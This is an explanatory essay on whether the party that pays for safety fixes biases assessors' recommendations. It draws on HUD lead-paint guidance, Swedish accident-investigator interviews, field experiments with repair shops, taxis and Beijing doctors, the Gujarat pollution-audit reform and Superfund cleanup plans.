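# Does the party that pays for safety fixes shape what safety assessors recommend?

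## How paying for a fix could change safety advice

Safety assessors, such as building inspectors, auditors, accident investigators and outside evaluators of AI models, examine systems for hazards and may recommend remedies. Their advice includes a finding, which describes a hazard and how serious it is, and a recommendation for what to do about it. An owner, company, insurer or government usually pays for the remedy, and the assessor often knows roughly what that party can afford before giving advice. The question is whether this knowledge changes the advice.

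Lead paint in old American houses is a simple example. *Risk Assessment and Reevaluation* (2019), a chapter of guidelines from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, describes an assessor who finds window sills covered in lead dust and deteriorating lead paint. If the owner "has very limited resources", the most appropriate course is to remove the dust and stabilise the paint. If the owner has more money, perhaps the entire window should be replaced. The advice changes with the owner's means, although the sills and the danger to a child living there are the same in both cases.

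The advice has changed with who pays, though nothing about this is underhand. HUD wants to reduce children's exposure to lead without raising the cost of housing unnecessarily, and cleaning a windowsill this month may well protect a child better than a new window that is never installed.

### Three roles that one client can hold

The word "client" covers three roles here. The commissioning party selects and pays the assessor. The remediation payer pays to carry out the recommendation. Study control is the power to decide what the assessor examines and which remedies the study compares. Either of those parties, a regulator or the assessor may hold it.

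The owner in HUD's example typically holds all three roles, hiring the assessor, agreeing the scope of the work at the start, and paying for any repairs that follow. But different parties can hold these roles, even when only one window is involved. HUD lists prospective buyers among the people who ask for an assessment, and a buyer may hope that the seller will pay for the repairs. In federally assisted housing, federal rules set part of what the assessor must do, which reduces the owner's control over the study, and public money may cover some of the work.

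Each role can influence the advice differently. A commissioning party can hire a different assessor next time. A party with study control can prevent anyone from estimating the cost of the new window. A remediation payer with neither power can still refuse to pay, and an assessor who expects a refusal may recommend a cheaper fix. Paying the assessor from an independent fund would therefore remove the pressure to please the commissioning party, but not the pressure to please the remediation payer. Conversely, an assessor hired by the owner might recommend very generous repairs if an insurer were paying for them. Proof that inspectors are lenient with the firms that hire them would not settle whether they are also lenient with whoever pays for repairs.

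### Where cost can act

Cost can influence the scope of a study before anyone has found a hazard. Under HUD's procedure, the assessor and client agree on whether to do a full risk assessment, a paint inspection or both, and a dwelling in good condition may get only a lighter screen. If some sampled units in a block of flats have lead dust, the assessor and owner decide whether it is more cost-effective to test more units or to clean all the untested ones. This is a sensible way to spend money, but it also gives the payer a say in what the assessor examines.

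Many things besides the payer influence scope, though. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, point to the arbitrary rules by which investigators decide when to stop looking for causes, and to the assumptions about accidents behind those rules. A study may be narrow only because of the investigator's training.

The study gives the decision-maker a list of possible remedies, and cost can shorten that list without anyone striking anything out. In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2010) interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators and found that many investigations stop at "preventable causes", the level at which a currently practical remedy exists. An investigation that stops there never reaches a deeper cause whose remedy would be expensive or unfamiliar. Some of the investigators said that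 cost played no part in their work, while others acknowledged that it influenced which actions they chose, sometimes leading them to choose a cheaper remedy until a better one became available.

The most direct evidence concerns the assessor's own draft. Anticipatory filtering means leaving out or softening a recommendation because the assessor expects the payer to refuse it. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012), in *Olycksutredning och sedan* ("Accident investigation, and then?"), analysed 25 interviews with Swedish investigators from fields including roads, railways, shipping, nuclear power and healthcare. They identified seven ways of dealing with a recipient who is short of money. At one extreme, investigators demand the measure whatever it costs. At the other, they practise anticipatory filtering by not proposing measures they think the recipient will consider too expensive.

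The other five approaches keep the expensive remedy under consideration, or at least do not let the investigator's guess about what the recipient can afford determine the recommendation. Some investigators follow the balance of cost and benefit that the legislator has set. Some leave the weighing entirely to the recipient. Some attach a price to each proposal, and some work out proposals at several prices. Others recommend the expensive measure even though they expect the recipient to refuse it; one investigator thought that a recipient might eventually accept a proposal after seeing it in several investigations.

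Investigators also softened recommendations. In one case they believed that a 30 km/h limit through a whole town was justified, but doubted that motorists would accept it, so they proposed the limit for a shorter stretch of road. They feared resistance from drivers rather than from a budget holder, but the draft changed in the same way. Since the investigators described these habits themselves, the interviews are decent evidence that filtering happens, though not of how often.

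The draft then goes to internal review, where a manager, a colleague or sometimes the client reads it before it becomes final. HUD encourages clients to ask for revisions for clarity and compliance with regulations. Neither reason covers a request to drop the most expensive option, but a client could make such a request in the same way. There is less evidence for this stage. Some of the investigators in *What you find is not always what you fix* reported that management was not always happy about criticism, and that this made it harder to examine management's own part in an accident. Their accounts concern displeasure more than cost, and apply to findings as much as to remedies.

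The last stage is the recipient's decision, which HUD firmly assigns to the owner rather than the assessor. If the assessor recommends replacing a window and the owner repaints it to save money, the recommendation still exists, and a tenant, a court or a later assessor can compare it with what the owner did. This is the only stage at which cost can affect the outcome without changing the advice. A response duty, which obliges the recipient to accept a recommendation or give reasons for refusing it, is therefore limited because it doesn't cover recommendations the assessor never made.

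### An illustrative model

A little arithmetic helps to show how these influences differ. The model below is an illustration and not a description of how assessors actually think. Let B be the harm that a remedy avoids and C its cost, in the same units, and let λ (lambda) be the weight that the assessor gives to the payer's cost. The assessor recommends the remedy with the highest value of B − λC. With λ = 1, a unit of cost counts exactly as much as a unit of harm. Take three remedies for one hazard:

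| Remedy | B | C | B − λC at λ = 0.25 | at λ = 1 | at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 5 | 1 | 4.75 | 4 | 2 |
| Middle | 9 | 3 | 8.25 | 6 | 0 |
| Dearest | 12 | 9 | 9.75 | 3 | −15 |

An assessor with λ = 1 recommends the middle remedy. One who barely counts the payer's money (λ = 0.25) recommends the most expensive, and one who counts it three times over (λ = 3) recommends the cheapest. Going from the cheapest remedy to the middle one avoids 4 more units of harm for 2 more units of cost, which is worth it only if λ is below 2. Going from the middle remedy to the most expensive avoids 3 more units of harm for 6 more units of cost, which is worth it only if λ is below 0.5. The advice is the same for any λ between 0.5 and 2, so an assessor could feel considerable sympathy for the payer without it affecting the recommendation. Near either threshold, though, a slight change in λ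 could change the recommendation.

The recommendation can also change while λ stays at 1. If the assessor works under a budget cap of 2, only the cheapest remedy fits. If there is no cap but whoever controls the study has deleted the middle remedy from the option list, the assessor compares the remaining scores, 4 and 3, and honestly recommends the cheapest remedy. The same happens if the payer supplies the cost figures and reports the middle remedy's cost as 6 instead of its true cost of 3, because this lowers its score to 3.

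All of these situations produce the same recommendation, so someone who has only the final report cannot tell them apart. Yet they call for different safeguards. Protecting the assessor's independence may help with an inflated λ, but it does not help when a remedy was missing from the list before the assessor began to compare.

### Weighing cost is not in itself bias

A good assessor considers cost. At λ = 1, the most expensive remedy in the table is poor value no matter who pays, because it adds 6 units of cost to avoid 3 more units of harm. Advice shows payer bias only if it changes with the payer while the hazard and the remedies stay the same.

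British workplace safety law explicitly distinguishes the cost of a safety measure from the duty-holder's ability to pay for it. Employers and other duty-holders must reduce risks "as low as is reasonably practicable". Under the leading case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board* (1949), this means weighing the risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble needed to reduce it. A duty-holder may reject a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says a duty-holder's ability to afford a measure "is not a legitimate factor" in assessing that cost, and its inspectors may not take the firm's size or financial position into account.

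HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340 more, 40 of them permanently. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE multiplies the casualties by its 2003 money values for them, the annual chance and the number of years, which gives a benefit of £9,283 for removing the risk altogether. It then allows for a "disproportion factor", which is how many times the benefit a measure can cost and still be worth doing. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely in this case, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

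The disproportion factor is roughly the reciprocal of λ. A measure fails HSE's test when C divided by B exceeds the factor, which is the same as B − λC being negative with λ equal to 1 divided by the factor. A factor of 10 therefore corresponds to λ = 0.1. The two rules differ when several measures pass. HSE compares each measure with the present situation and expects the duty-holder to adopt the one that leaves the least risk, provided its cost is not grossly disproportionate. All three remedies in the table cost less than the harm they avoid, so all three pass even with a factor of 1, and HSE's rule selects the most expensive. The B − λC rule with λ = 1 selects the middle one. It is debatable which rule is better, but neither depends on who pays.

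The weight on cost may legitimately vary with the hazard, and HSE thinks it should. The greater the risk, the larger the disproportion between cost and benefit it will accept. The cost itself, C, may also differ between payers for good reasons. A new machine guard that slows production costs a busy factory more than an idle one, and HSE lets duty-holders count such losses, so different advice to the two factories need not be bias.

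By this standard, HUD's window is a case of payer bias, though an open and well-meant one, because HUD takes the owner's poverty into account, which HSE would not allow. However, HSE judges whether a firm has obeyed the law, while HUD's assessor helps an owner choose a fix. HUD also limits its flexibility by not accepting paint stabilisation as sufficient where rubbing surfaces shed lead dust, even if the owner is poor.

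The stage at which the budget affects the advice arguably matters most. HUD also wants the report to set out the range of acceptable measures and rank them by initial cost. An assessor who does this, and adds that cleaning and repainting is the best course on a small budget, leaves the choice to the owner and shows everybody else what the options were. If the report mentions only cleaning and repainting, the budget has narrowed the options before the owner sees them.

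### What would count as evidence

The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that recipients agree to carry out, is usually the easiest figure to obtain, but it is a poor guide to payer bias. Suppose an assessor recommends ten costly repairs and the owner accepts four. A second assessor, facing the same hazards and owner, foresees the six refusals and recommends only the other four repairs. The acceptance rate rises from 40% to 100%, but the owner carries out the same repairs, and six hazards now have no recommendation on record. A high rate could also mean that a third party is paying and the recipient has no reason to refuse. A low rate could mean that the assessor recommends repairs even when the owner is likely to refuse them, or that the advice is bad.

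In practice, acceptance rates depend on how much the advice asks for. According to a Nuffield Foundation project overview, the British government accepts around 40% of recommendations from select committees, the parliamentary committees that scrutinise it. Calls for small policy changes are more likely to succeed than calls for significant change, about a third of which do. A committee could presumably raise its acceptance rate by asking for less.

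A better study would ideally give assessors the same case, with the same remedies at the same prices, and randomly tell each one that either the client or someone else will pay for the repair. The assessor's fee and the person who hires the assessor would also have to stay the same, or researchers couldn't separate their effects from the effect of who pays for the repair. Researchers would also need to record findings and recommendations separately, because an assessor may report the hazard accurately but recommend a lesser remedy.

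Ordinary records rarely allow a comparison in which only the payer differs, because rich and poor owners have different buildings, and rich owners may order wider studies. The second-best option is to compare advice before and after a change in the rules on who pays, if the hazards are alike. Successive drafts of one report can show that a remedy was dropped, but finding out why may require other documents.

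Suppose a clean experiment finds that assessors recommend cheaper repairs when the client pays and more expensive ones when an insurer does. The payer evidently affects the advice, but this difference alone doesn't show whether assessors recommend too little work when the client pays or over-recommend (advise more work than the hazard requires) when the insurer pays. To find out, researchers also need an independent judgement of what the hazard requires.

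## Field experiments that changed who pays

Researchers can know exactly what a repair requires if they cause the damage themselves. Economists have used this method, or something close to it, in computer shops, taxis and hospitals, sending in customers who had identical problems but said different things about who would pay. In all these places, the expert who judges what the customer needs also earns money from providing it, which a safety inspector usually doesn't. In another experiment, on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, factories still paid for their own clean-up but no longer chose or paid the auditor.

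### A computer with one broken part

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, tested computer repair shops in Austria. They destroyed the memory in identical computers, checked that nothing else was wrong, and took the machines to 61 randomly selected shops. Replacing the memory normally takes half an hour at most. Every customer asked for a receipt, but some said they would pay the bill themselves and the others said their insurance would cover it.

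The shops repaired 58 of the 61 computers. According to *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016), a University of Cologne press release, the average bill was €70.17 for customers who paid themselves and €128.68 for insured customers, 83% more. In five of the insured cases the shop also carried out useless repairs, and those bills averaged €200.58. Among the 27 shops that listed their hours on the invoice, labour averaged 33 minutes for uninsured customers and 61 minutes for insured ones. The extra 28 minutes account for €41.11, or about 70%, of the difference in the average bill.

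Only part of this is over-recommendation. Economists call it overtreatment when a shop replaces a working part, whether it misjudged how much work the computer needed or only pretended to. Billing an hour for a half-hour job is overcharging, and the shop may have diagnosed the fault correctly but lied about the time. The five needless repairs are the clear evidence of overtreatment here.

The researchers also asked 15 repair shops to choose among five possible reasons why insured customers pay more. Most chose the explanation that these customers care less about keeping costs down because a third party is paying. The survey was small and its subject slightly embarrassing for the shops, but the answer is consistent with the higher bills for insured customers.

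### Taxi rides on expenses

Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013) tested the same idea on taxi drivers in Athens in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*. Moral hazard is people's tendency to take less care over costs that someone else bears. It is "second-degree" when the seller expects this carelessness and raises the price or the amount of service, even if the customer has asked for nothing extra. To isolate the drivers' reaction, the researchers gave every passenger the same script.

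Two men and two women took separate taxis from the same place to the same destination, a minute or two apart. All four said they weren't from Athens and asked for a receipt. One man and one woman added that their employer would reimburse them. Each passenger carried a GPS logger, so the researchers could calculate the correct fare for the distance driven and tell a detour from a false charge.

The final version, published in 2017, covers 400 rides, and Balafoutas summarizes its results in an LSE Business Review article. Drivers charged dishonestly on 37% of the rides with reimbursement and 20% of those without, and the average price rose by 6.7%, but the routes didn't get longer. The 2013 paper covers 256 rides and has a smaller gap, 35.2% against 22.7%. Most of the overcharging in that sample was bogus surcharges, for example on trips to the airport or the port. Nearly all the increase came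 from male passengers, whom drivers overcharged on 14% of ordinary rides and 37.5% of reimbursed ones. Drivers overcharged women more often than men on ordinary rides, and reimbursement made little difference for women.

A taxi detour corresponds to unnecessary work, so this experiment found overcharging without over-recommendation. Balafoutas and his co-authors suggest two reasons. A fake surcharge uses no fuel, and a passenger who is indifferent to the fare still minds arriving late. The second reason probably applies to safety repairs too. An insurer may pay the full price of a new fire door, but installing it still disrupts the occupants, so an assessor may expect some resistance even when they know the money is available.

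The experiment shows that drivers respond to who is paying, but it doesn't establish why. They may have thought a reimbursed passenger was unlikely to complain, or felt less guilty about cheating a company than a person. Balafoutas and colleagues doubt the guilt explanation because it doesn't account for the lack of detours. But a driver who was willing to cheat the employer and reluctant to harm the passenger would avoid detours, since they waste the passenger's time.

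### Prescriptions in Beijing

An experiment in hospitals is the most relevant to safety assessors because it varied the expert's own earnings as well as who paid. Lu (2014), in *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions*, studied top-rated hospitals in Beijing in the summer of 2010. These hospitals could then sell drugs for 15% above wholesale, and a doctor's pay often depended on the hospital's revenue. Doctors usually earned nothing from drugs that patients bought elsewhere.

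Lu and an assistant told doctors they were visiting on behalf of a relative in another region, as is common in China. They described one of two invented patients. The first was a 66-year-old man with high blood sugar, high blood pressure and slightly raised triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. His blood sugar and blood pressure required drugs, but medical guidelines advised against drugs for triglycerides at that level. The second was a 65-year-old man whose blood pressure remained high despite his medication.

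The patient had either government insurance or none, and the visitor told the doctor either that she would buy the drugs at the hospital or that the patient would buy them at home. Lu randomly assigned the four combinations, with 49 visits for each. The table gives the average monthly cost of the drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure, and the share of doctors who prescribed the unnecessary triglyceride drug to the first patient.

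| Patient | Drugs bought at the doctor's hospital | Drugs bought elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Insured | 425 yuan; 64% | 325 yuan; 28% |
| Uninsured | 299 yuan; 40% | 307 yuan; 40% |

When the doctor stood to gain, the total prescription bill, including any triglyceride drugs, was 43% higher for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Doctors prescribed more drugs to insured patients and chose brand-name versions more often. They prescribed triglyceride drugs in 64% of visits for insured patients and 40% for uninsured ones. This difference is the most direct measure of over-recommendation because the prescriptions can be checked against the guidelines. It is less certain than the difference in cost, since it is based on 25 visits in each group and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064).

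Lu tested two explanations for such a gap. Doctors might prescribe better drugs to insured patients out of consideration, because those patients can afford them, much as HUD's lead-paint assessor recommends a new window to an owner with more money. They might also prescribe more out of self-interest, because the hospital sells the drugs. If consideration were the main reason, the gap should persist when patients buy the drugs elsewhere. Instead, it shrank from about 126 yuan a month to about 17, a gap that is not statistically significant. Lu concludes that the doctors' financial interest explains about 80% of the extra spending on insured patients.

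The doctors' financial interest had no visible effect on its own either. Prescriptions for uninsured patients cost about the same whether or not the doctor would profit. Lu's explanation is that a doctor who profits from a sale wants it to be large, but earns nothing if the patient finds the price too high and doesn't buy, which is less likely when the patient has insurance.

The model from the previous section can represent this with one addition. Suppose the expert earns a share g of the remedy's cost. The score becomes B − λC + gC, so the effective weight on cost is λ − g. Among the three remedies in the earlier table, the most expensive scores highest only if this weight is below 0.5. Let g be 0.3 for an expert who sells the remedy and 0 for one who doesn't, and suppose insurance lowers λ from 1 to 0.6 because the expert expects less resistance. An expert who sells to an uninsured customer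 has a weight of 0.7, and one who sells nothing to an insured customer has a weight of 0.6, so both recommend the middle remedy. An expert who sells to an insured customer has a weight of 0.3 and recommends the most expensive remedy, which shows that two influences that are each too weak to change the advice can change it together.

Two other studies support this. Lu cites a study of Japanese prescriptions by Iizuka (2012), in which doctors choosing between brand-name and generic drugs responded to price only if they expected to keep some of the money. *Physician Agency in China* (2019) examines a rule that required Chinese physicians to reduce drugs' share of medical spending. For insured patients only, physicians cut drug spending but raised other spending, so the total stayed the same. Neither study was a randomised experiment, but both cover ordinary practice rather than invented patients.

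### What changes if the assessor doesn't sell the remedy

A fire inspector on a fixed fee earns nothing extra from recommending a sprinkler system. The closest match in these experiments is Lu's comparison of insured and uninsured patients who planned to buy their drugs elsewhere, so that doctors earned nothing extra from prescribing more. The two groups differed only in who paid, and the difference in what doctors prescribed was small and could easily be due to chance.

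Lu's result does not rule out that the payer affects a disinterested expert. The estimate of 17 yuan has a standard error of 23, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly 30 yuan less for insured patients to 60 yuan more, which would be a fifth of the average prescription. Lu also designed the patients to seem fairly well off. One was already taking an expensive brand-name drug, and if a doctor asked about an uninsured patient's finances, the answer was "middle income". Several doctors said they would choose inexpensive drugs because the patient had no insurance, and they might have economised more for somebody who was obviously poor.

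Even with nothing to gain, about a third of the doctors prescribed the unnecessary triglyceride drug. Lu suggests that some did so out of habit and that others didn't want to disappoint a visitor who had raised triglycerides as a concern. Safety assessors plausibly have similar reasons to recommend too much. An inspector who asks for an extra fire door will probably avoid blame if there is a fire, and the request costs the client nothing if an insurer is paying. None of these experiments varied the expert's liability, so they can't show how strongly the wish to avoid blame affects recommendations.

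The advice in these experiments also took a different form from a safety assessment. The computer shops did the work and presented a bill, and the taxi drivers made no recommendation. A written safety recommendation usually goes to someone who can question it, get a second opinion or refuse, which gives an assessor less room to exaggerate. The researchers also knew the correct answer in advance in the computer-shop and triglyceride experiments, whereas real assessors are often unsure how much work a hazard needs. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of uncertainty in the laboratory in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets*.

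It probably also takes little to change a safety assessor's expectations. The taxi passengers added only one sentence and never asked for anything more expensive. The Swedish accident investigators who left out measures they thought too costly also acted on a guess about the payer, although their guess led them to recommend less.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In Gujarat, auditors reported too little pollution. A scheme that the state's High Court introduced in 1996 requires factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the scheme worked before the researchers changed it. The plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollution, recommended control measures and sent the report to the plant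 and the state regulator. The plant both commissioned the audit and paid for any fixes.

As safeguards, the scheme barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

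The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
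- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. For suspended particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the backchecks, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

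The backchecks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. A wish to please clients doesn't seem to explain this, since a very clean plant would surely like the regulator to know. Duflo and colleagues suggest that inventing a reading just under the limit cost less than measuring and documenting a very low one, so auditors filed false reports to save money as well as to please the plants.

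Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting remained. For particulates, 39% of the auditors' readings at these plants still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

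About six months after the last audits, plants in the new scheme also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The researchers think those readings are genuine because the plants had a history of violations.

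The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Accurate findings led to cleaner water at these plants, where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

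### How much credit the central pool deserves

Duflo and colleagues never tested the central pool alone, which matters for anyone who wants to copy it for factory auditors or evaluators of AI models. They introduced the changes as a package, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. They also doubt that the parts would work well alone. If a central pool paid auditors but plants still chose them, plants could look for a lenient one. If auditors received higher fees without backchecks, they could keep the extra money and invent readings as before. If there were backchecks but no random assignment, auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

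Some evidence bears on individual parts of the new scheme, although it doesn't come from random assignment. Reported pollution at plants in the scheme fell during the first year as they cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Plants under the old system had no such jump. This suggests that accuracy pay improved the reports even with assignment, central payment and backchecks already in place. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a backcheck at one of their clients in that system.

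The package cost about $1,300 more per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

The experiment also provides more evidence about findings than about recommendations. Auditors advised plants on pollution control under both systems, but the researchers measured the accuracy of the readings and the plants' emissions, so it's unclear whether the advice improved. Recommendations would be harder to check than readings, because two competent engineers may disagree about whether a plant needs a new filter, while a second team measuring the same chimney can expect a similar number. A backcheck on recommendations would need a second assessor to examine the same plant independently, and some way to decide which disagreements were reasonable.

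### The direction of the effect

The experts in these experiments erred in the direction that paid them, so the results don't support a general rule that assessors favour expensive remedies or cheap ones. Computer shops and doctors provided more than the customer needed when they earned from the work and a third party paid for it. Third-party payment removed an obstacle to selling more. Gujarat's auditors understated pollution when they depended on the plants they audited for their fees. The plants had a reason to want low readings because they were liable for the clean-up, and they could influence the readings because they hired and paid the auditors.

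After the reform, the Gujarat plants still had to pay for any clean-up, and their auditors knew this. Yet false passes fell by about 80% once the plants lost their influence over the auditors and someone began checking the readings. So making a client pay for the remedy need not bias a finding if the client can't reward the assessor for a convenient one. Whether this also holds for recommendations is less certain, because an auditor with no financial tie to the plant may still leave out fixes they expect it to reject.

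## Toxic waste cleanups under the US Superfund law

The United States has unusually good records of what assessors proposed for its worst toxic waste sites. For each site, a public document describes the possible remedies and the one the government chose. The polluter ran the study behind that document at some sites and the government ran it at others, and either could end up doing the cleanup. Researchers can therefore examine, at least roughly, whether the remedy depends on who pays for it or on who controls the study.

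### From site study to cleanup plan

Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980. It makes landowners, the companies that produced the waste and some of the hauliers who dumped it liable for the cleanup. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), courts have interpreted this liability as strict, joint and several, and retroactive, so a company may owe the whole bill even if it broke no rule, produced only part of the waste and did so before 1980. If nobody liable can be found or can pay, a public trust fund pays. The law calls the liable parties "potentially responsible parties"; "polluters" is a convenient shorthand, although some of them only own the land.

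*Superfund Problems With the Completeness and Consistency of Site Cleanup Plans* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how a site gets its remedy. The site study has two parts. The finding comes from a remedial investigation, which measures the contamination and estimates the risk to people and the environment. The option list comes from a feasibility study, which then draws up and compares possible remedies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposes one remedy, invites public comment and records its final choice in a cleanup plan. In choosing, it must weigh nine criteria, including permanence, cost, and acceptance by the state and the local community. EPA or the polluters then carry out the plan.

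EPA chooses the remedy at every site, but it often lets polluters run the site study under its supervision. Whoever runs the study generally hires a private contractor to do it. A polluter who runs one therefore commissions the work, has a good deal of control over it, and usually expects to pay for the cleanup too. EPA relies on polluters because it can't afford to do everything itself. In 1992, estimates for cleaning up the worst sites ranged from $100 billion to $300 billion, at least six times what Congress had authorised for the fund.

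### Containment and treatment

The dispute over polluters' influence is mostly about two kinds of remedy, treatment and containment. Treatment destroys the waste or permanently reduces its toxicity, volume or ability to spread, for example by burning contaminated soil or solidifying it. Containment leaves the waste as it is and keeps people away from it, typically by covering the ground with a waterproof cap.

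Capping contaminated soil is cheaper than incinerating it because nobody has to dig up and process the soil. *Paying for Permanence* (Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) collected cost estimates for sites where factories had soaked timber in preservatives such as creosote. Containment cost an average of $79 per cubic yard in 1987 prices, and on-site incineration cost $555. But a cap stops working if it cracks or the waste beneath it leaks into groundwater, whereas incineration destroys the creosote permanently.

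In 1986 Congress told EPA to prefer treatment to containment wherever practicable. Containment can still be the right choice, such as at a huge landfill of mildly toxic rubbish, or where the contaminant is asbestos, which treatment can't do much about. A higher rate of containment at sites where polluters pay is therefore suspicious only if those sites are similar to the ones where the government pays.

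### The case against polluter-run studies

*Coming Clean* (1989), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, accused EPA of accepting weaker remedies to get polluters to pay. EPA divided its sites into an enforcement programme, which pursued polluters, and a fund programme, which spent public money. In 1988, 42% of enforcement plans for dealing with the source of contamination relied on containment or land disposal, compared with 12% of fund plans. EPA chose methods that destroy the waste in 14% of enforcement plans and 44% of fund plans.

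These figures can't separate the effect of running the study from the effect of paying for the cleanup, because polluters at enforcement sites often did both. The Office of Technology Assessment also compared individual sites with similar contamination. At the Brown Wood Preserving site in Florida, where polluters had hired the contractor for the study, 94% of the cancer-causing chemicals went to a landfill in Alabama. This remedy cost about $2.4 million; burning the waste on site would have cost $5.4 million. The plan allowed 100 parts per million of these chemicals to remain in the soil. At a similar site in southern Maryland, which had no polluter able to pay, the limit for surface soil was 2.2 parts per million, and EPA chose incineration as part of a $38 million cleanup.

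A third site, L.A. Clarke & Son in Virginia, is more revealing because EPA ran the study itself. The same company had operated the Maryland site, and the two sites had similar amounts of contaminated material. Yet in Virginia EPA chose to flush the soil and use bacteria to break down the chemicals, at about half the cost. It accepted a cancer risk ten times higher when setting the soil limit to protect groundwater, and did not evaluate on-site incineration. A few months later, a polluter agreed to carry out the plan.

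This looks like anticipatory filtering by the government, but EPA also wanted the wood-treatment plant to stay open, and incineration would have required removing its buildings. The Office of Technology Assessment chose only a handful of sites, so these cases show how a polluter's willingness to pay could affect a cleanup plan, but not how often it did.

EPA had its own reason to worry about money. *Other Cleanup Programs and Superfund*, a chapter of the same Office of Technology Assessment report, argued that EPA's managers had tried to limit the programme's cost, partly by choosing cheap remedies. A former EPA administrator had also told Congress that it was unwise to choose a remedy that could not go ahead because polluters refused to settle. Under this kind of pressure, a polluter can influence the remedy without controlling the study.

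The Office of Technology Assessment considered control of site studies important enough to propose that only the government should run them. It had noticed that EPA's plans often copied passages word for word from polluters' documents. Polluters strongly opposed the proposal. They said they often had better technical staff than the government, followed EPA's rules and left the final decision to EPA. An industry-backed study of 21 sites in one EPA region found that polluters' studies were as good as EPA's, but the Office's own, wider research found otherwise.

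### EPA and GAO count the plans

EPA responded to its critics in June 1990 with *Comparative analysis of remedies selected in the Superfund program*. The analysis compared cleanup plans based on polluter-run studies with those based on EPA-run studies. It also compared sites by who was expected to do the cleanup, to detect influence from polluters who hadn't run the study but might do the work. GAO later reported that the analysis covered 238 plans from fiscal years 1987 to 1989 and found generally similar patterns of treatment and containment. EPA attributed the remaining differences to the sites themselves and found no evidence of improper influence.

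GAO thought EPA's figures contradicted this conclusion. Treatment was at least ten percentage points more common in plans based on EPA's own studies. EPA had also counted a plan as treatment if it treated any of the waste. At the Doepke landfill in Kansas, for example, the polluter planned to treat hazardous liquids from some underground ponds and put a cap over most of the waste. About 20% of the plans mixed the two methods this way. EPA had made smaller mistakes too, such as counting one plan twice.

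GAO then did its own count of 317 plans, adding a mixed category and another year of plans and leaving out sites owned by the federal government. Containment was the only method in 63 of the 148 plans based on polluter-run studies (43%) and 43 of the 169 based on EPA-run studies (25%). At the EPA-run rate, about 38 of the plans based on polluter-run studies would have used containment alone. A simple significance test suggests that chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 800 samples.

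GAO checked whether polluters simply had more sites that were hard to treat, and found that the types of site suited to containment were divided about equally between the two groups. The gap also appeared among municipal landfills alone, where containment was the only method in 25 of 31 plans based on polluter-run studies (81%) and 14 of 26 based on EPA-run studies (54%). Treatment was more common after EPA-run studies in each of the four years, although the gap varied a lot.

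The polluters argued instead that EPA exaggerated the risks and therefore demanded needlessly expensive cleanups, while their own studies described the risks accurately. Cleanup contractors added that polluters' sites were often working factories, where digging up the waste would interrupt production and might expose workers to more of it. GAO's site types don't distinguish working factories from closed ones, so its comparison can't rule out this explanation.

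The gap may also have been temporary. After GAO finished its audit, EPA examined the 1991 plans and reported that treatment was about equally common after both kinds of study, but GAO did not check that analysis.

### Who ran the study and who did the cleanup

GAO's most useful comparison groups the plans by who ran the study and who did the cleanup, because EPA often ran the study itself and then persuaded polluters to do the cleanup. The table shows the four combinations.

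| Who ran the study | Who did the cleanup | Remedies in the plans |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | EPA | Treatment common |
| EPA | Polluters | Treatment common |
| Polluters | Polluters | Least treatment and most containment |
| Polluters | EPA | Not compared (under 5% of plans) |

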